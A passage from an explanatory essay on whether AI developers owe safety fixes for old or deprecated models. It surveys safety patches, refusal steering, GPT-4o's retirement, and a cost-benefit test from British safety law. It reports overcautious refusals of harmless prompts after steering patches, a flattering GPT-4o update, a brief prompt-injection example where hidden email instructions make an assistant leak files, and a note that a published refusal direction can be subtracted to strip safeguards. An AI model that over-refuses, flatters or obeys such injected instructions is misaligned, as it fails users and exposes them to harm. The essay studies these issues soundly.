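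Wu collected 61,846 posts with the campaign hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 57,419 clear enough to classify, 4,540 (about 8%) were mainly about routing, safety restrictions and similar changes, fewer than were about trust in OpenAI or about people's experiences with GPT-4o. Wu used an AI model to sort the posts, and people who post under a campaign hashtag are not typical users, so the figures do not measure how many ChatGPT users objected.

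It is harder to establish whether routing made people safer, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. Keeman and Keeman ran 14 scripted conversations, on subjects such as grief, self-harm and loneliness, five times each with GPT-4o and two newer models. An AI system then scored every answer from 1 to 10.

GPT-5-mini, the newest of the three, was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis, with an average score of 9.20 against 8.41. Early in a conversation with a child who self-harmed, GPT-4o scored only 3.6, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice, scoring 7.64 in the conversation about panic attacks, against 9.68 for GPT-4o. The models' empathy scores were almost the same.

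OpenAI did not say it was routing people to GPT-5-mini, so these scores do not measure the router. They do suggest that switching to a newer model is easier to justify for conversations about suicide than for every emotional conversation, because a newer model can be better at one part of safety and worse at another.

### Changing the weights

A developer can also train the model further and publish the result. This changes the weights, so it can alter behaviour the developer didn't intend to change. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, and OpenAI rolled it back. Restoring the previous weights is probably the simplest safety fix, but it works only when those weights don't have the fault and the operator controls the copies.

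Further training can need very little data. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) tried to repair models that had become unsafe through fine-tuning. It trained them on a single example, in which an assistant refuses to help bypass security checks. In one test on three models, harmful fine-tuning had raised the success rate of harmful requests to between 96% and 100%, and the repair lowered it to between 0% and about 16%. These models had learned to refuse before the harmful fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to a fault that was there from the start.

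### The learned prefix of Arif and colleagues

The closest imitation of a software patch comes from Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*. Their patch leaves the weights alone and adds a short learned prefix in front of everything the user writes. The prefix takes up the space of 50 tokens, but consists of numbers that need not correspond to any words. The researchers made it as follows:

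1. They gave the same prompts to the old model and to a safer reference model, and collected the answers. They needed only the reference model's text, so it could be a competitor's hosted model.
2. They started the prefix from an ordinary instruction, such as "Generate safe responses", converted into numbers.
3. They adjusted those numbers until the old model, reading the prefix before each prompt, tended to reproduce the reference model's answers.
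4. They then used pairs of answers, a safe one from the reference model and an unsafe one from the old model, and adjusted the prefix to favour the safe one.

In the last step, training minimises −log σ(β*r*), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting, here 0.1. *r* measures how much more the prefix raises the probability of the safe answer than that of the unsafe one. If the prefix doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one, *r* is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. A larger *r* gives a smaller loss, so training increases *r*. Imitation alone barely reduced toxic language, and training on the paired answers alone made the writing worse.

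For the smallest LLaMA-2 model, the prefix has about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% as many as the model. The prefix file is 4.71 MB, while the model is about 13 GB. Training the prefix took 1.7 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 96 hours for the reference model. This comparison slightly overstates the patch's advantage, because someone has to make the reference model first.

To test for toxic language, the researchers had each model continue each of 120 difficult prompts 25 times and counted the prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. To test for gender bias, they counted sentences containing words such as "he" or "her" in descriptions of people whose gender the prompt did not give. To test for compliance with harmful requests, they used 320 prompts from HarmBench, a standard test, and had another AI model judge the answers.

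| Test | Model | No patch | Written safety instruction | Patch | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a toxic continuation | Llama 2 7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| | Aya 23 8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Sentences with gendered words | Llama 2 7B | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| | Vicuna 7B | 31% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| | Vicuna 13B | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
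| Harmful requests that succeeded | Gemma 2 9B | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
| | Mistral 7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |

The prefix did much better than a written instruction in every row. It also stopped three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. All three worked every time on the unpatched models and never on the patched ones, although one was limited to five attempts per request.

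The perfect scores on harmful requests are less impressive than they look because Arif and colleagues had deliberately trained the unpatched models to be compliant, so the patch was undoing a weakness they had introduced. They also didn't test whether the patched models still answered harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would also score 0% on HarmBench.

The bias results have a similar problem. In Vicuna 13B, gendered words disappeared from the text, but a measure of the model's underlying preference for one gender fell only from 0.45 to 0.43. In two published examples from Vicuna 7B, the prompts described a friend who likes grey and a friend who likes collecting. The patch removed the bias, but the model continued both prompts with almost the same sentences, beginning "is very social and outgoing", and left out nearly everything specific to each prompt.

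Even the size of the reduction in toxicity is uncertain. The main test gives 12.5% for the patched Llama 2, but another experiment in the same paper, apparently with the same number of prompts and continuations, gives 43%. Both figures are much lower than the nearly 100% measured without the patch.

The models mostly kept their general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the two Llama models' scores fell by less than one percentage point, while Aya 23's fell from 49.4% to 44.0%.

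The most serious limitation appeared when the researchers tried to fix several faults in turn. They trained Llama 2 against toxicity, then bias, then harmful requests. The first patch reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation to 43%, but after the third the share had risen to 85%. Keeping a separate prefix for each fault was worse, at 93%, and averaging the three prefixes undid almost all of the benefit. The method therefore could not reliably fix three faults in a row, whereas a software vendor can issue a patch every month without bringing back the previous month's flaws.

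The experiment used only small models from 2023 or 2024, so it provides little evidence about the largest current systems. Their age matters less for fixing old models, because people still use models like these and may need a fix they can install themselves.

### Later patches and their side effects

Several groups have since looked for a single patch that works on many models derived from the same original. Such a patch would help with models like Qwen, which has a great many derivatives. *TRACE* (2026) trains one safety patch for each original model and reuses it on later fine-tuned versions. *Patcher* (2026) deals with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when they appear in a prompt.

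Han and Takahashi patch a model without further training. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the original model, average its internal activity for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference gives a direction *v* associated with safety. They then add λ*v*(*v*ᵀ*W*) to each weight matrix *W* that they patch, which multiplies the part of the matrix's output along *v* by 1 + λ. In their main tests on small models, λ was 0.2, a 20% increase. Finding the direction took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor.

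Fine-tuning had lowered the average safety score of eight models derived from a small Llama model by 4.9 points. The patch raised it by 8.5 points, so the patched models were on average safer than the original. It restored little of the general knowledge they had lost in fine-tuning. Four models derived from Qwen had not become less safe on average, but they had become much more likely to refuse harmless requests. The patch made them safer, though the versions that gained the most on safety tended to lose more on other measures.

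Han and Takahashi do not claim that the patch resists an attacker who adapts to it. They also warn that publishing it could help attackers, because someone who knows which direction strengthens refusals can subtract it instead of adding it. Publishing a software patch carries a similar risk.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) ran the check on harmless requests that Arif and colleagues' experiment lacks, but on different patches. They tested four steering methods, which adjust a model's internal activity while it runs. They started with 50 harmful prompts that each model had answered. For each prompt, they wrote 19 harmful variations, including translations and misspellings, and ten harmless prompts with similar wording or structure. For example, a question about a weapon's history might share its key words with a request to build one.

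| Method and model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Similar harmless prompts answered, before and after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST, Gemma 4B | 18% → 87% | 99% → 28% | −17.2 points |
| CAST, Llama 8B | 31% → 82% | 97% → 71% | −0.1 points |
| AlphaSteer, Qwen 3B | 40% → 93% | 99% → 94% | −4.9 points |
| AdaSteer, Mistral 7B | 32% → 77% | 99% → 96% | −11.9 points |

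A stable exam score is not enough to show that a fix did little damage. After the fix, Llama's general knowledge was almost unchanged, but it refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones. Mistral with AdaSteer answered the similar harmless prompts but did much worse on the exam. Arif and colleagues relied on the same exam to argue that their prefix did little damage. The prefix works differently and might do better, but someone would have to test it on similar harmless prompts to find out.

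### Warnings and withdrawal

When no repair works well enough, a developer can publish a warning that describes the fault, lists the affected versions and recommends a filter or a newer model. The warning does not change existing copies of the model, so it helps only if the people running them read it and act on it, and those who want the dangerous behaviour will ignore it.

Withdrawal is much more effective, but only for a hosted model, because downloaded copies keep working. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. OpenAI made the final removal on 13 February 2026, after 15 days' notice. On 17 February it also removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the version that gave programmers roughly what ChatGPT users had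 been getting.

Retiring GPT-4o ended whatever risk it posed in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but OpenAI did not present the retirement as a safety measure. It said newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities people had asked for, and that few people still chose GPT-4o. OpenAI also promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses" in its newer models, which suggests that some complaints about them were fair.

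After the first removal, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that AI companies should not shut off a model without warning unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. That exception matters because anyone who reads about a fault can exploit it during a long notice period.

### Users who wanted nothing to change

Any fix that changes a model's answers has a drawback for people who chose an old version because it was stable. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts about GPT-4o's first removal, and about 13% described practical dependence on it. Some users had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around its particular outputs. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, paraphrases one user as saying that safety updates were blocking conversations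 they'd "had safely for months".

A silent fix is especially awkward for businesses and researchers who have pinned a version. Suppose a charity uses a pinned model to sort messages from victims of violence. If the developer applies a fix like the one tested on Llama 8B without announcing it, the model may start refusing some messages because they contain violent words. The charity's staff may take weeks to find the cause, since neither its program nor the version name has changed. A researcher who repeats an old experiment on that version could get a different result and wrongly conclude that the original was mistaken.

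An optional fix avoids this, but it leaves some people without protection. Customers who never read announcements will stay on the unfixed version. Someone who is using the model to cause harm has good reason to decline the fix. The person at risk may also not be the one who decides, since a company can pin a model that its customers talk to.

OpenAI updated chatgpt-4o-latest over time but left the dated releases of GPT-4o unchanged. In March 2025 it said it planned to bring the latest improvements to a dated release. It had not done so by August 2026, according to Wu, and the newest dated GPT-4o was still the one from November 2024. Customers who wanted a fixed version therefore had to do without any later changes, including improvements.

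A developer could reduce the conflict by giving each fixed version a new name and announcing what had changed. Customers could test it beside the old one for a few weeks before the developer withdrew the unfixed version. If the danger were urgent, the developer could switch all customers to the fixed version at once and tell them the same day. The charity would still have to deal with the refusals, but it would know that the fix had caused them.

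## Do AI developers owe fixes for old model versions

An AI developer can usually do something about a dangerous fault in an old model, but that doesn't prove that it owes anyone a fix. One argument for such a duty is based on a comparison with Windows XP. The comparison works well when the people running the model want the fault fixed, but badly when the danger comes from the person running it.

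### The argument from Windows XP

The argument starts from the claim that Microsoft owed XP users the patch it gave away in May 2017. Not everybody accepts that claim, but someone who does might reason as follows:

1. A software vendor owes a fix for an old version if people still use it, a flaw in it could do serious harm, its users want a fix, and only the vendor can supply one. All of this was true of XP.
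2. People still use old AI models that their developers no longer promise to maintain.
3. Some of these models have faults that could do serious harm.
4. The people who run the models want the faults fixed.
5. Only the developer can fix them.
6. The developer therefore owes a fix.

Whether the comparison holds depends on who is running the model, as four hypothetical cases illustrate. A developer has deprecated a hosted model but will serve it for two more months. A hospital has pinned one release of a hosted model to summarise doctors' letters, after testing that release on its own records. A company has built a customer-service product on an open-weight model from 2024. A fraudster has downloaded that model's weights to write convincing letters to pensioners.

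| Case | In use without promised maintenance? | Could a fault do serious harm? | Does whoever runs it want a fix? | Can only the developer fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated hosted model | Yes, until retirement | Yes | Usually | Yes, apart from filters that customers add |
| Release pinned by a hospital | Perhaps not | Yes, to patients | Yes, if it can test the fix first | Yes, apart from filters that the hospital adds |
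| Open-weight model in a product | Yes | Yes, to the company's customers | Yes, if it hears about the fault | No |
| Same weights held by a fraudster | Yes | Yes, to strangers | No | Nobody can without the fraudster's cooperation |

The hospital's model may still be supported. Customers can pin a version that the developer still sells and recommends, and the developer then has a stronger reason to fix it than Microsoft had to fix XP. But the hospital has good reason to be careful about fixes, because it tested only the old version and, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) warns, a new one may behave differently.

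The company with the customer-service product is in a better position than XP's owners were. Microsoft kept XP's source code secret, so outsiders could seldom repair it. Anyone who has a model's weights can train the model further or add a filter, and a company that sells a product has its own responsibility to its customers to do so. A small company may lack the skill, and the developer probably knows the model best. Even so, the claim that only the developer can help is much weaker for open weights than it was for XP, though it remains strong for a hosted model whose weights are secret.

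### Willing users and misusers

WannaCry attacked Windows XP computers from outside, so their users could protect themselves by installing a patch, whatever the attackers wanted. But a fraudster who uses an old AI model to write scam letters runs it on their own machine, and will decline any fix that makes the model refuse. A pensioner who receives one of the letters has no copy of the model to patch.

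How much a fix for open weights helps also depends on the type of fault. If hidden instructions in an email can make an AI assistant send its user's files to a stranger, the user is the victim and will want the fix, as with Windows XP. But someone who asks a model to write a fraudulent letter has little reason to install a fix that would make it refuse. Such fixes therefore protect users who install them and the people they serve, but do little against deliberate misuse.

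According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models from which someone has deliberately removed the safeguards, so people who want such a model often don't have to remove them themselves. A corrected release from the original developer would not change these versions.

Fixes for open weights can still help, because defaults matter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's potential users into four groups by skill and resources. Ordinary users don't modify weights, but rely on existing software and ready-made ways around the safeguards. A filter that anyone can remove will still prevent some accidents and deter some unsophisticated misuse. If a download site offers the fixed version first, many newcomers will probably take it without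 thinking about it.

The same framework also gives the best reason to doubt how much defaults can help. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified version for ordinary users to download. Defaults influence people who aren't looking for anything in particular, probably including some casual misusers but not determined fraudsters.

Most organisations that run a model are presumably not malicious, though nobody has a reliable count. A hospital, for example, gains nothing from a model that leaks its patients' records, so neglect is the likelier problem. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found references to 3,757 models flagged as vulnerable in 5,040 public code repositories, even though researchers and others had published warnings about such models. A code reference doesn't prove that anybody runs the model, but the same study found flagged models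 in 1,239 web applications on Hugging Face.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes how the team behind Keras, a widely used library for building AI models, extended the security measures of its new file format to the old one. But after the release of Keras 3.9.0, which contained critical security patches, people still downloaded versions from 2023 more often than most newer ones. Download counts are weak evidence of use, but they suggest that many users would also be slow to install a fix for a model, even if they were willing to.

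### Where AI models differ from Windows XP

The developer of a hosted model can switch it off for everyone within hours, which Microsoft could not have done with Windows XP. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both to comply with US export controls. It restored access on 1 July, according to a notice quoted by Willison (2026). A developer could suspend a faulty old model in the same way. It therefore has less excuse than Microsoft had for letting harm continue, but it can also end the harm without repairing the model.

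Switching a model off creates problems for other people, though. By June 2026, 14,723 scientific papers relied on at least one deprecated model, according to *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026). That was 71.6% of the papers that used closed models from major providers. About a third used at least one model that had already been shut down, so nobody can repeat that part of the work exactly. Wu also cites research that describes the withdrawal of a model as a "dispossession" of people whose relationships and habits depended on it.

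Moving to a newer version is also less clearly safe than it was with Windows. Upgrading from XP to Windows 7 did not make users more dangerous to others, but a newer AI model may refuse more harmful requests and still be more dangerous when somebody gets past its safeguards. When Anthropic released Fable 5 with new guardrails, Goldman (2026) reported that the company had initially judged its Mythos-class models too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding software vulnerabilities. *AI safety controls become transparent* reports that some requests blocked by those guardrails go to the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic evidently considers the older model safer for those requests.

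In other respects the older model is weaker. Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026) reported that some older Claude models still on sale would produce sexually explicit text that Anthropic's rules forbid, while newer versions resisted. Anthropic says such use is rare and doesn't prove that the models are equally weak in more dangerous areas. A developer therefore has to compare the particular fault with the dangers of the replacement, rather than settle the question by recommending the newest model for every purpose.

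Hosted models also have short lives. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites trackers that put the typical lifetime at 6–12 months, down from 18–24 months. Many of the main models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have lasted longer, but none has approached Windows XP's twelve and a half years of free security patches. A fix for a model with two months left can prevent only two months of harm. Downloaded weights have no retirement date, so the case for fixing them can last much longer.

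Some developers of open-weight models will close or lose interest. Meta published the Llama models, but in 2025 it suggested that it might keep its future "superintelligence" models behind paywalls, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). A change of strategy doesn't cancel whatever Meta owes to people who still use its older models, because the company still has money and engineers. A start-up that has gone out of business has neither, so its users must rely on somebody else for fixes. The published weights make that possible.

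### Positions on a developer's duty

Few authors or companies have taken a position on whether a developer must fix a model version it no longer supports. Most of the debate is about whether developers should publish weights and who should be responsible for any misuse.

*Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) comes fairly close to addressing this question. Buytaert, who founded the website-building program Drupal, argues that responsibility should fall on whoever controls the relevant choice. Model developers control training, testing and release, product builders control what data and tools the model can reach, and users control deliberate misuse. On this view, the developer of a hosted model has a continuing duty because it can still change what the model does. When a company builds downloaded weights into a product, much of that duty passes to the company.

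Buytaert's comparison with Drupal suggests that developers of open-weight models keep some responsibility for them. The Drupal project isn't responsible for a fraudulent website built with its code, but when somebody reports a vulnerability, it prepares a fix, publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. An open-weight developer could do the same for a serious fault, although Buytaert doesn't say whether this should cover old versions.

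Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, opposes making developers liable for misuse. In a 2024 passage quoted by Willison (2024), he compares a general-purpose model to a web browser, a calculator or a word processor, whose makers can't ensure that nobody uses them for harm. He argues that liability would leave only large companies able to build such tools, so governments should regulate risky applications instead. This is a good argument against liability for the fraudster's misuse, but it is less persuasive about faults that harm willing users, because browser makers routinely patch such faults, and Microsoft even patched one in XP in 2014.

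Others would put more responsibility on companies that distribute models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes liability for commercial distributors, cloud providers, hosting platforms and fine-tuning services when missing or defective safeguards cause foreseeable harm. Many of these companies could act on a fault even if the original developer had disappeared. A hosting site, for example, could put a warning beside the old file or offer the corrected one first. The paper also cites Wong's proposal for the R Street Institute, a US think tank, to shield developers of lower-risk open models from much of their liability.

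*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers who publish weights must accept safety responsibilities "as part of the openness itself". It mainly recommends investing in safeguards that still work after others modify the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists duties that governments could impose on the original developer, including monitoring what others do to the model and telling them about its limitations. These duties would cost much less than repairing every modified copy.

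Developers have mostly stressed caution before release. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls release irreversible and favours thorough testing, staged releases and support for defenders. The company's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also invites outsiders to report flaws and promises to work with them to "verify, remediate, and responsibly disclose" the problems. Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues with the safety organisation Concordia AI. It leaves as an open question who is responsible when somebody modifies a published model for harmful purposes.

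Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, and hopes at some point to make past models publicly available again. If it does, it will have to decide whether to give them its latest safeguards. Arif and colleagues, who designed the learned prefix that imitates a software patch, point out that slow and expensive major releases leave models in use "with known safety gaps". They argue that it is practical for vendors to close these gaps between releases, not that vendors owe users the fixes.

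### A test from safety law

British safety law offers a useful way to decide how much a developer should spend. The courts, notably in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* in 1949, decided that people responsible for a risk may refuse a practicable safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of the safety regulator's views, expresses this as a formula. A measure is not worth doing if

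cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

A factor of 1 would require only measures that cost no more than the harm they prevent, but the gross disproportion test requires a higher factor. As rules of thumb, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives factors of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. It has no fixed formula for choosing the factor and expects a judgement in each case.

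Nobody has to apply this test to an old AI model, but it suits the moral question because it requires real but limited effort. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hosted model has a 0.2% chance of causing a $2 billion loss in its one remaining year of service, an expected loss of $4 million. A $3 million filter would cut the risk by 40%, reducing the expected loss by $1.6 million, so it would cost about 1.9 times its benefit. The developer owes the filter if it must spend up to three times the benefit, but not if it must spend only as much as the benefit.

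Retiring the model immediately is the better choice if it would cost $1.5 million in all and avert 90% of the expected loss, or $3.6 million. The developer should then retire it even with a factor of 1. Adding the filter as well would cost another $3 million and avert at most $160,000 of the remaining expected loss.

The retirement cost has to include what customers spend on testing and installing a replacement. Otherwise, the developer could make retirement look cheap by shifting costs to them. The developer's own savings also count, and HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* subtracts such savings from the cost before comparing it with the benefit. For an AI developer, the main saving would probably come from freeing the computers that ran the old model.

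Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. If the yearly chance of the loss is 0.1% instead of 0.2%, the filter costs 3.75 times its benefit, and the developer no longer owes it at a factor of 3. If many hospitals have to repeat their tests, retirement might cost $12 million, or 3.3 times its benefit, and the developer would owe the filter instead. Nobody can estimate the chance of a rare disaster very precisely, so a developer should try several plausible figures before refusing a measure.

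HSE also recognises that these calculations can't be the only argument for refusing a measure and can't undermine established good practice. If most developers routinely put the same filter in front of every model they serve, one developer could not use such a calculation to justify leaving it out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies ideas from safety engineering to AI, notes that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the harm appears infinite, and then almost any cost would seem justified. The test is more useful for a serious but finite loss.

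Frontier AI developers mostly use other methods, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). They set capability thresholds that trigger safeguards, and many estimate marginal risk, the difference between a model's risk and some baseline. If the baseline is a newer model that anyone can download, an old open-weight model will usually look harmless. This is reasonable for fraud, because a fraudster would use the better model. But a company's customers suffer from the faults of the old model it runs whatever else is available, so the comparison doesn't measure the risk to them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also warns that moving baselines can hide a gradual rise in total risk.

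### When the developer cannot retire the model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can roll back every published copy of an open-weight model, so its developer lacks the cheap and effective option in the example.

The filter also prevents less harm. In this example, the expected loss is still $4 million a year, half from faults that harm willing users or the people they serve and half from deliberate misuse. Willing users who account for half of their group's risk install the filter, and no misusers do. The filter averts 40% of $1 million, or $400,000 a year. At a cost of $3 million, the developer would owe the filter at a factor of 10 but not at a factor of 3.

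The answer changes again if people will run the model for another five years. If the developer pays for the filter once and the same users keep it installed, the filter averts about $2 million in harm. It then costs 1.5 times its benefit, so the developer owes it at a factor of 3. A duty to fix open weights can be stronger in the long run than in any one year, even though the fix reaches fewer people.

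A warning is much easier to justify. Suppose it costs $50,000 and persuades users who account for a tenth of the willing group's risk to replace the model, which removes 90% of their expected loss. The warning would avert $180,000 in expected losses in the first year.

| Measure | Cost | Harm averted | Cost ÷ benefit | Owed at a factor of 1? | Owed at a factor of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on hosted model, one year | $3 million | $1.6 million | 1.9 | No | Yes |
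| Retirement of hosted model | $1.5 million | $3.6 million | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Filter for open weights, one year | $3 million | $0.4 million | 7.5 | No | No |
| Filter for open weights, five years | $3 million | $2 million | 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Warning about open weights, one year | $0.05 million | $0.18 million | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |

### Which duties remain in each case

A software vendor might owe users of an old version a new fix, a warning, the release of a fix it has already made, or the freedom to have others repair the product. The argument for a duty is stronger for some of these than for others.

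| Case | Write a new fix | Warn | Release an existing fix | Let others repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated hosted model | Yes, unless retirement is better or the cost is grossly disproportionate | Yes | Yes | Only by allowing customers' own filters |
| Release pinned by a hospital | Yes, on the same terms, with time for testing unless the danger is urgent | Yes, directly | Yes, as a separately named version | Only by allowing the hospital's own filters |
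| Open-weight model in a product | Only for a serious fault, if enough users are likely to install it | Yes, publicly | Yes | Yes |
| Same weights held by a fraudster | No | Yes, but to likely victims and defenders | No, for the fraudster's sake | No |

If a developer still hosts a deprecated model, it should normally apply any filter it already uses on newer models, provided the filter works on the old one, since the extra cost may be small. If nothing works well enough, the developer should retire the model earlier than planned. It doesn't have to publish the weights so that others can repair them, because it could then never contain the fault.

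The hospital has the strongest claim to a warning, because the developer knows who it is and the patients can't protect themselves. A useful warning would describe what is wrong and what has changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) proposes checking whether providers disclose safety differences between versions, such as how often each refuses requests, and whether they repeat their safety evaluations after an update. Patients may also deserve to be told if a faulty summary could have affected their care. The Capitol Forum's *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* argues for similar notice in another setting, saying companies should tell people which messages came from the sycophantic model that OpenAI rolled back.

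The developer of the open-weight model owes less to the company with the customer-service product, because the company can change the model itself. The developer should still put a warning where people download the weights, publish any corrected version it has, and use a licence that lets others share their repairs. It should also release its tests for the fault unless they would mainly help attackers. The company has to do the rest for its own customers, including finding out which model its product contains.

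A later fix to the model can't protect the pensioner from the fraudster. The developer can warn banks and others who might stop the fraud, but its best chance to limit what the fraudster could do came before it published the weights. Tse and colleagues consider removing hazardous material from training data one of the most durable safeguards, because users can't easily add knowledge that a model never learned. This works better for dangerous biology than for fraud, because a model needs the same skills to write a fraudulent bank letter as a genuine one.
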